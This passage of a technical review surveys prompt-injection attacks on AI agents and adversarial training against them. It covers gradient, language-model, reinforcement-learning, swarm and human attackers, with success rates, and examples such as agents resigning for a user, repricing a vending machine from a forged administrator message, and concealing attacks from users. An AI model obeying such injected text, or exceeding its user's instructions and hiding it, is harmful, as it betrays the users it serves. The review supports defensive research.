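The result of a re-test depends on the attacker as well as the defense. The parallel with images is weaker here because no attack on text is as dependable as projected gradient descent is on images. Researchers have therefore tried gradients, language models, attackers trained by trial and error, and crowds of people.

### Why gradients beat people on images

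A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three color values each), here on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m(x) be the margin, in logits, by which the classifier prefers the right label, so that the attack succeeds once m falls below zero. Suppose that m starts at 3 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every entry of its gradient is either +0.05 or −0.05. One step of projected gradient descent moves each number by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the margin:

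x′ = x − α · sign(∇m(x)).

With α = 2/255, the margin falls by about

α · Σ |∂m/∂xᵢ| = (2/255) × 3,072 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2.

Each number changes the margin by only about 0.0004, but all these effects are in the same direction. After three steps, the margin is below zero and no number has moved by more than 6/255, which is within the usual limit of 8/255. If the attacker had picked the directions at random, most of the effects would have canceled out, and one step would typically have changed the margin by about 0.02.

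A person cannot see whether to raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 numbers, but a computer can calculate this for all of them in one backward pass through the network. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack recomputes it at every step. Rando, Zhang and colleagues report in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that gradient-based attacks outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases.

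### How GCG searches through text

GCG, the gradient search used in many of the re-tests, tries to do the same with words. The attacker chooses a reply y* that the model should give and looks for tokens that minimize

L = −log p(y* | prompt with the attacker's tokens).

To get a gradient, GCG writes each token as a row of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. The loss then has a derivative for each of these numbers. Replacing token a with token b should change the loss by about

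∂L/∂e_b − ∂L/∂e_a,

where e_a and e_b are the entries for a and b in that row. GCG uses these estimates to make a shortlist of replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best and starts again.

GCG's gradient estimates are accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The attacks on SecAlign had the same problem. GCG also changes one token at a time, so it can't combine thousands of small effects. With 30 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 3 million possible replacements at each step. Hofer and colleagues tried 256 per step for 800 steps, or about 205,000 in total, which is less than a tenth of the options at the first step.

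The loss is also a less direct measure of success for attacks on agents than for attacks on image classifiers. An image attack succeeds when the margin is below zero, but an attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent calls a particular tool with the right arguments, such as the attacker's address in the recipient field. Tool calls are long and break easily, so Hofer and colleagues used GCG to search for strings that would make the agent say, in a plain sentence, that it will do what the attacker wants. This worked better than optimizing for the call itself, but an agent can agree and then get the call wrong. They also had to discard strings that became different tokens when converted to text and back.

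### Language-model search against gradients

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, the black-box attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection. A second model rates the agent's response to each version from 1 to 10, and the search continues from the best. They used their 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker's goals from AgentDojo. The targets were GPT-5 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but TAP could not run on Gemma because there was no compatible software.

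The table shows attack success rates on Qwen3-4B. A single-task injection is written for one known user task, while a universal injection has to work across many tasks.

| Attack | Model writing the injections | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP | GPT-5 mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| TAP | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |

With GPT-5 writing the injections, TAP did almost twice as well as GCG, without access to the target model's weights. A universal TAP run took about 2.4 hours, compared with about 22 for universal GCG. But with GPT-5 mini writing the injections, universal TAP did worse than universal GCG, so TAP's strength depends on which language model it uses. A defense that withstood TAP in 2024 may therefore fail when a stronger model writes the injections.

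The models writing the injections sometimes refused to help. GPT-5 mini sometimes returned a correctly formatted injection that warned the agent not to trust the instructions in it. Better prompts for the writer reduced these failures, so a black-box result can depend heavily on details unrelated to the defense. TAP's judge was also unreliable. Only 52 percent of the injections it predicted would hijack Qwen3-4B did so.

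Gradients hardly helped GCG in two comparisons. Pandya and colleagues found that GCG did as well against SecAlign when it picked its candidates at random instead of using gradients. Hofer and colleagues later repeated the comparison on two of AgentDojo's four environments, where the random version succeeded in about 33 percent of trials and the gradient version in about 25 percent.

This undermines some advice from 2018, which was to suspect masked gradients if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random sampling found adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. Something very similar now happens on Qwen3-4B with no defense in place. These signs therefore don't show that a prompt injection defense is masking gradients, because the gradient attack is weak even without the defense.

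Transferring attacks from one model to another, which worked against defensive distillation, is also harder. Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The strings succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Universal strings succeeded 7.7 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test covered only GCG's strings, which are mostly gibberish, and not the readable injections that TAP generated.

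Most of TAP's injections against Qwen3-4B claimed some authority and told the agent to drop its task. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like the document the agent was looking for, or presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. GPT-5 also often stopped to ask the user a question, which protects users who read the question.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

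The attacker model in TAP does not learn from one task to the next. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights so that it becomes more likely to write injections like those that succeeded. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer this way in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Three of these researchers had helped design SecAlign.

For each goal, the attacker writes a group of injections, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

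Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Injections with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every injection in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn. A group of K injections, each with a probability s of success, is informative with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

At s = 0.001 and K = 8, this is about 0.8 percent, or one group in 125. An attacker may never make any initial progress against a well-defended model.

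Wen and colleagues got around this by training the attacker against an easy model and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for fooling only one. Some of what the attacker learned on the easy model then worked on the hard one. An attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B never hijacked GPT-4o in their test, but one trained against both succeeded 98 percent of the time.

Across ten models, RL-Hammer's best success rates ranged from 72 percent, on GPT-5, to 100 percent. After training against the 8B version of Meta SecAlign, it reached 99 percent on the 70B version, compared with 5 percent for GCG. The injections were fluent and often polite, although the training did not require this, and they evaded three of the four detectors tested. With an extra reward for avoiding detection, RL-Hammer evaded all four.

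These rates come from InjecAgent, where the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. On AgentDojo, which offers many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 26 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training also took about 99,000 queries to each target (310 training goals, eight injections per goal and 40 passes). A criminal could run those queries on a private account and then send each victim a single email, but the provider might well notice the queries.

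*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) deals with the missing rewards differently. (This is Xin Chen, not the Sizhe Chen of StruQ and SecAlign.) Its attacker, AutoInject, uses a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model compares each new injection with the best so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. This estimate is part of the attacker's reward, so the attacker can learn even when both injections fail. It gets at most 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker goal.

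On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58 percent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24 percent for the best fixed attack text. Against GPT-5 nano, the figures were 11.5 and 1.6 percent. On a set of especially hard tasks, AutoInject hijacked Meta SecAlign's 70B model in 22 percent of cases, while the fixed texts succeeded in at most 3 percent.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their attacker to see what each contributed. In AgentDojo's banking environment, the full version succeeded 98 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 nano, which is easily hijacked, and a version without the comparisons or any training succeeded 91 percent of the time. Against GPT-5 nano, the rates were 37 percent for the full version and 17 percent for the reduced one. Training the attacker matters most when the target is hard, so comparing attackers on an easy target can make them look equally good.

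AutoInject reportedly beats TAP on Qwen3-4B by 42.5 percent to 36.6 percent. The TAP figure comes from Hofer and colleagues' run with GPT-5 mini writing the attacks. With GPT-5 writing them, TAP reached 44.6 percent, which is higher than AutoInject's score. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with its own automated attack, shows how much the training budget matters. In its tests on GPT-4o mini, RL-Hammer and a similar attacker, PISmith, did better against nearly every defense when given their full published training, although the benchmark's own attack stayed ahead on eight defenses.

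Failed attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, as happened in *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They trained two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, directly against two of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and tested them on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 cases. Neither attacker succeeded once, even with ten injections per case.

Yin and colleagues then kept PISmith's algorithm and the same small attacker model but changed only the order of the targets, training first against GPT-5 nano, then Luna and finally Terra. With ten injections per case, the attacker broke 93.8 percent of cases on Luna and 45.0 percent on Terra. With one injection, it broke 69.6 percent on Luna and 18.3 percent on Terra.

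The order of the targets mattered because the attacker needs to succeed at least occasionally against each next target. When training started with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano, the attacker's success rate on Luna was only 1.4 percent. When training skipped Luna, its success rate on Terra was only 1.6 percent. The final attacker also broke 47.3 percent of cases on GPT-6 Luna, a model it had never trained against, again with ten injections per case.

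In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to run an attack until more effort stops helping. Here, more effort of the same kind would probably have kept producing zeros. When an image attack makes no progress, researchers can usually inspect and repair its gradient, but they have far fewer clues about what to change when an attacker in training gets no rewards.

### A public competition

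People can also try an idea that no one has rewarded before. The largest test of human attackers is the competition mentioned earlier, with about 600 attempts per person. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The company Gray Swan ran the competition with help from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

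In some of the 41 scenarios, the agent used ordinary tools such as email, in others it wrote code, and in a few it operated a computer through screenshots. Participants wrote the text for one marked place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code repository. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the site hid the names and ordered the models differently for each person.

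In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary, so a user who sees only the summary has no reason to suspect anything. Earlier benchmarks mostly ignored concealment, so their attack success rates include hijackings that an attentive user would have noticed.

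Participants broke every model, and 8,648 attacks succeeded, about 3 percent of attempts. The success rate was 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's, because every failed draft counts as an attempt and participants chose where to spend their effort. The organizers also switched off the filters that some companies put around their models, as well as extended reasoning on most models. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound because real attackers rarely see the conversation. The bound applies only to attackers of similar skill who get a single turn. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly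 constant rate until the end, so the participants had not run out of ideas.

Afterwards, the organizers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Participants could adapt a successful text from one model to another, which may inflate these figures but doesn't explain why transfer was so one-sided. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasizes the same pattern. GCG's strings also failed to transfer from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, so an attack developed on a weak open model is a poor test of a strong closed one.

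A few people produced many of the successful attacks. One participant submitted all 63 versions of a template telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. The template worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A competition's results therefore depend partly on whether someone with the right idea happens to take part.

The competition had no automated attacker, so its results don't show whether people are better attackers than programs. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human participants beat the automated search, but GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker, has since outperformed people.

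### A swarm of agents

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a more elaborate search in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. It uses 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy from a collection that had worked against an older Gemini model. The agents test injections on the target, leave notes for one another and can look up the best results so far. Each agent may query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per scenario.

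The test has 100 scenarios. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood pressure reading. The agent has tools for both. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the tool the attacker wants with almost exactly the right arguments. But the attackers see a score that gives partial credit, so they can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

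The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. Each column heading gives the model that ran the attacking agents and the number of queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
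| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted everything that the three weaker attackers tried within 150 queries, although a separate analysis puts its resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash at 99.1 percent, so the perfect score may be slightly too high. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, resistance fell to 87 percent at 150 queries and 66 percent at the full 320. A test with only the weaker attackers would have made Argon look nearly invulnerable.

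The attackers improved further when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35 percent of scenarios when Argon had no strategies to start from. That fell to 5 percent when the researchers added each successful strategy to a shared collection during the test. Most evaluations start afresh on each case, but real attackers have no reason to.

Two features of the test made the attackers' work easier. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other outside defenses that normally surround Gemini, and they chose harmless actions as the attackers' goals. A model that would refuse to send a password to a stranger may still record a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows the right person's instructions, not whether it recognizes danger. They add that several harmless steps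 can amount to a harmful one. Still, the 66 percent resistance in this test does not measure how often attackers could steal data from Gemini's users.

In a smaller experiment, a version of the swarm run by GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo cases, with malicious goals and the model's normal outside defenses switched on. It succeeded in only 6 cases. With harmless goals and no outside defenses, GLM-5.3's swarm had broken the same model in 89 percent of scenarios. But it had only 25 queries per case on AgentDojo, instead of 150, so the drop cannot be attributed to the defenses alone.

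Kurakin and colleagues also write that human attacks may be nearly exhausted, because fewer than 1 percent of the attacks from Gray Swan's competition still work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this is a static test with attacks that developers have had time to study, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would come up with today.

### Whether the problems have become harder

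In 2025, before most of these results, Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argued that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problem of slightly altered images, which remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

They say "harder to define" partly because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. This problem applies to jailbreaks much more than to prompt injection, and they acknowledge that an attacker who wants an agent to send an email has a clear goal. The other reason is that neither attack has a counterpart to the limit ε, which let researchers compare image defenses against the same attacker.

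Prompt injection is harder to solve because neither attackers nor defenders have a reliable way to search for text that works as an attack. Defenders therefore train mostly on attacks they already know.

Language models often judge whether an attack succeeded, and an attack may fool the judge along with the target. A defense that filters its output with the same judge would automatically get a perfect score. AgentDojo avoids this problem by using programmed checks instead, but these only work in simulated environments that take a lot of work to extend. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier tests.

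Rando and colleagues record four opposing views. One is that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one. On this view, researchers could set artificial limits on text, such as a maximum length, but have chosen to study realistic attackers, so the slow progress reflects more ambitious goals. Rando and colleagues partly agree, but they still want some researchers to work on narrow, well-defined problems, because progress on those can be measured.

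Others argue that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, while a classifier must still recognize real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent questions. The argument doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it.

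Some people think several imperfect layers of defense, partly kept secret, may make successful attacks rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that it also keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. The AgentDojo experiment with Gemini's external defenses is a small example of both effects, since the attack rarely worked and nobody outside Google can easily tell which layer stopped it.

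The last view is that models are already getting safer. Rando and colleagues answered that newer models might be better on average but hardly better in the worst case, and that evaluations were too weak to tell. Kurakin and colleagues' results now support the optimistic view better than the evidence available in 2025 did. Against the same attacker with the same 320 queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1 percent of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 66 percent. But Argon is both the most robust target and the strongest attacker in the study, so the same advance improved attack as well as defense.

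## Training on fixed attacks and training against an attacker that keeps learning

Defenders can use a strong attacker to improve a model, because every successful attack can become a training example. They can collect attacks once and train on that fixed set, or keep generating new attacks against the model as it changes. Researchers working on image models found that the second approach produces much more robust models. Developers of language models have been testing it since 2025, but their methods for finding attacks are less reliable than those used for images.

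### Adversarial training for images

Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, whose network held up in the 2018 re-test, described their training method as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true label and δ for a change no larger than ε. L is the loss, which is high when the network gets the label wrong, and E is the average over the training images.

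The inner loop holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to search for the change δ to the image that raises the loss most. The outer loop is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the altered image instead of the clean one. After each small weight update, the inner loop runs again on new images, this time attacking the updated network.

The outer loop needs only the worst change for each image. If δ* is that change, then, under smoothness conditions that real networks meet only roughly,

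∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

A small step that lowers the loss at δ* therefore also lowers the worst-case loss over all permitted changes. This argument fails if the inner loop returns a change much weaker than δ*. Training then lowers the loss at a point that did not determine the worst case, so the worst-case loss may not fall.

The images in a precomputed collection of adversarial examples fooled an earlier network. After training on them, the new network classifies them correctly, but an attacker who runs the search again finds other images nearby that fool it.

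Single-step attacks can be generated against the current network throughout training, but they are too weak to prepare it for stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on one such attack, the fast gradient sign method. The network correctly classified about 95 percent of single-step adversarial images and 90 percent of clean ones, but it misclassified every image from a many-step attack. A network that does better under attack than without one has learned to recognize traces of the attack, which in this case depend on the true label. Training on single-step attacks can also teach a network to mask its gradients.

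Cascade adversarial training, which kept only 15 percent accuracy in the 2018 re-test, combined single-step attacks with precomputed images from an already defended network.

Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of the inner loop per CIFAR-10 image, which takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 95 to 87 percent. Later researchers made models more robust by using larger networks and training on many computer-generated images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, and about 94 percent on clean images.

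From the trend, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent, and that reaching that level by scaling alone would be impractical. They estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent on such images, because some changes within the limit alter what a tiny photograph seems to show. After years of work and a great deal of computation, about a quarter of images were still open to attack.

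### Gemini 2.5 and attacks on its predecessor

Google's May 2025 report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, shows the same problem in a language model. In its tests, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation written by an attacker. The conversation also contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends this information to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the information nor the earlier conversation, so the same injected text has to work across many conversations.

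The researchers used three automatic attacks to write such texts. The first was a version of TAP. The second, actor-critic, gives an attacking model the probability of the harmful function call and uses another model to suggest improvements. The third, beam search, adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise that probability. In every setting, at least one of the three attacks succeeded on more than 70 percent of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defenses. A highly successful text could cost less than ten dollars to produce.

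They then built a training set for Gemini 2.5. They generated a wide range of conversations and tools, collected attacks that had worked, and had a model rewrite those attacks into many thousands of variants. To give Gemini a good response to imitate for each successful attack, they added a warning to the prompt after the untrusted text and kept the answers in which Gemini ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and added some reinforcement learning.

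On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. The fine-tuning data had not included the tools in these prompts, so the model had generalized beyond its training examples. But when the researchers ran their attacks again against Gemini 2.5 itself, the attacks succeeded much more often. The table shows how often they succeeded in stealing a passport number.

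| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The researchers write that without the new attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. They also report an average reduction of about 47 percent, which is the mean fall in percentage points over the six rows. That average overstates the model's robustness, because an attacker would choose TAP. Training roughly halved TAP's success rate for the email tool and hardly changed it for the calendar. However, the comparison may understate what the training achieved, because Gemini 2.5 was also generally more capable than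 Gemini 2.0, and the researchers suspect that this made it easier to attack in plain language.

Optimizing new attacks against a defended model does not always make them stronger. In an earlier experiment on Gemini 2.0, the researchers paired their three attacks with eight defenses that needed no retraining. Attacks optimized against the defended model did at least as well as attacks optimized without the defense in 16 of the 24 pairings, but did worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect an effect like gradient masking. If a defense interferes with the search for attacks in this way, a developer who uses that search to generate new training attacks would be training on weak examples.

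Training also worked better in combination with a warning. A reminder not to expose private information, placed after the untrusted text, cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8 percent with Gemini 2.0, and the rate was 6.2 percent with Gemini 2.5. The drawback of such a reminder is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

### Retraining the Atlas browser agent

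ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attack and retraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions in response. It can then revise and retest the draft before committing to a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outsiders.

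When the attacker finds an attack that works, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks that the current version fails to resist. OpenAI also uses the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. In one attack the attacker found, an email told the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

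This is much closer to the two loops used for images than Gemini's training was, because the attacks adapt as the model changes. OpenAI had shipped a retrained agent to all Atlas users by December 2025, but it published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI expected that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

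### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models and never meant for release. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training as self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The software picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defending models.
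2. It picks a place where a stranger could plausibly write, such as a search result or the body of an email. It also sets a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent post a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a stranger could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
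5. The defender works on the task with the injection in place. The attacker earns a reward if its goal is met, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

In this game, the defender gets no reward for stopping whenever a text looks suspicious, because an agent that does so is safe from injections but useless to its user.

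The attacker's weights retain what it learned in earlier rounds, whereas the inner loop for images starts from scratch for every picture. That saves a lot of searching, but it creates a new risk that the attacker may settle on one trick that works and use it everywhere, a failure known as mode collapse. The defender then learns to resist that trick and little else.

Wallace and colleagues saw this happen in early runs with a single defender. To fix it, they trained the attacker against many defenders that were robust in different ways, so that no single trick would beat them all. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had found separate weaknesses. Training the attacker against a frozen defender made it good against that defender and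 worse against others.

A smaller experiment tested the lesson from images more directly. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and a model that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections, where the attacker writes as the user or developer. Because even the frozen attackers could write new texts, the experiment doesn't measure how much worse training on a fixed list of texts would have been.

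OpenAI trained the full version starting from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented training run for safety.

### GPT-Red against people and real systems

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues had analyzed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, while people found one in 13 percent. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training.

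The gap is large, but GPT-Red and the human participants worked under different conditions. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1 itself, while the participants did not know which model they faced and spread their effort over many. Part of GPT-Red's advantage clearly came from this access. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still, which shows that its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

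GPT-Red then attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office over Slack. It practiced on a simulation, then sent its finished attacks to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included false data that made the message appear to come from an administrator.

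In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### What the results for GPT-5.6 show

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, so it did not keep learning as GPT-5.6 trained. But it had trained against a changing population of defenders, which should have made its attacks more varied than those of a model trained against a single defender.

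The table shows the main results. Each rate in the last column is either the share of attacks that succeeded or the share that GPT-5.6 resisted.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | The individual attacks | 0.05% succeeded |
| Live attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | The scenarios | Below 4% succeeded |
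| Hardest held-out sets | GPT-Red | Stronger attacks, new datasets or a whole new domain (agentic coding) | From just over 50% to 89% resisted |
| Replay of the competition's attacks | People | The writers and the scenarios | 100% resisted |

These are real improvements over earlier models. GPT-Red's predecessors discovered a kind of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 resisted this attack 5.2 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9 percent of the time. OpenAI also reports no loss in general ability and no increase in needless refusals. But the models differ in other ways besides this training, and OpenAI had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ), so it is not known how much of the improvement came from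 GPT-Red itself.

The 0.05 percent figure is the most impressive, but it is also the least informative about attacks in a stranger's email. It covers only direct injections, and the attacker that wrote them also wrote the attacks used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn against this kind of test in their checklist.

The held-out sets partly answer this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding tasks, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 percent of attacks under these conditions, which shows that it learned something more general than the texts it had seen, but its failure rate was far higher than 0.05 percent. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since the researchers say that noise keeps any model from a perfect score on some sets.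 Although OpenAI held out attacks, tasks and domains, it used the same attacker for training and testing, so any kind of attack that GPT-Red cannot find would be missing from both.

In the live exercise, GPT-Red could at least adapt to GPT-5.6, because it could query the model while writing its attacks. The result still can't be compared with the 84 percent for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. The "below 4 percent" for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios broken after many attempts could be much higher. On the other hand, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally surround the model, which made attacks easier than they would be in practice.

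The human-written attacks test for the blind spot more directly. Their writers had no connection with GPT-Red, so GPT-5.6 cannot have resisted them only by recognizing GPT-Red's style. OpenAI's graders first counted one success by mistake. But the test was static, because OpenAI only replayed texts written for other models in 2025, and nobody revised them when they failed. Kurakin and colleagues found that recent Gemini models, which were trained without GPT-Red, also resist nearly all of these attacks.

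A better test would have people, or an attacker trained elsewhere, attack GPT-5.6 itself. Yin and colleagues tested two other versions of the model this way. With ten injections per case, their small attacker broke most cases on GPT-5.6 Luna and nearly half on GPT-5.6 Terra. These results do not contradict OpenAI's 0.05 percent figure, which comes from a third version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from different tasks. But they make it doubtful that GPT-Red's low success rates would hold for every attacker.

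OpenAI hopes for a cycle in which training against each more robust model improves the next attacker, and training against each stronger attacker improves the next model. Nothing in the image literature rules this out. Mądry and colleagues' network also withstood attackers other than the one it was trained against. But others had seriously tried to break that network, and its threat model set a precise limit on the attacks. Text has no agreed limit on which attacks the inner loop should search, so training covers only those the attacker can find. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, a target that had resisted weaker attackers fell to a stronger one, which suggests that this training may miss many attacks.

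### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Mode collapse may also explain a surprising result from November 2026. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents retrained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack than agents retrained on a smaller set.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 percent. PISmith also produced a larger set of successful injections. He and colleagues then retrained each model on each set, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate good responses.

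They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training, and counted the most successful of the three. The table shows those attack success rates. Its last column is for PIPETTE, their own attacker, which gets an extra reward for variety.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
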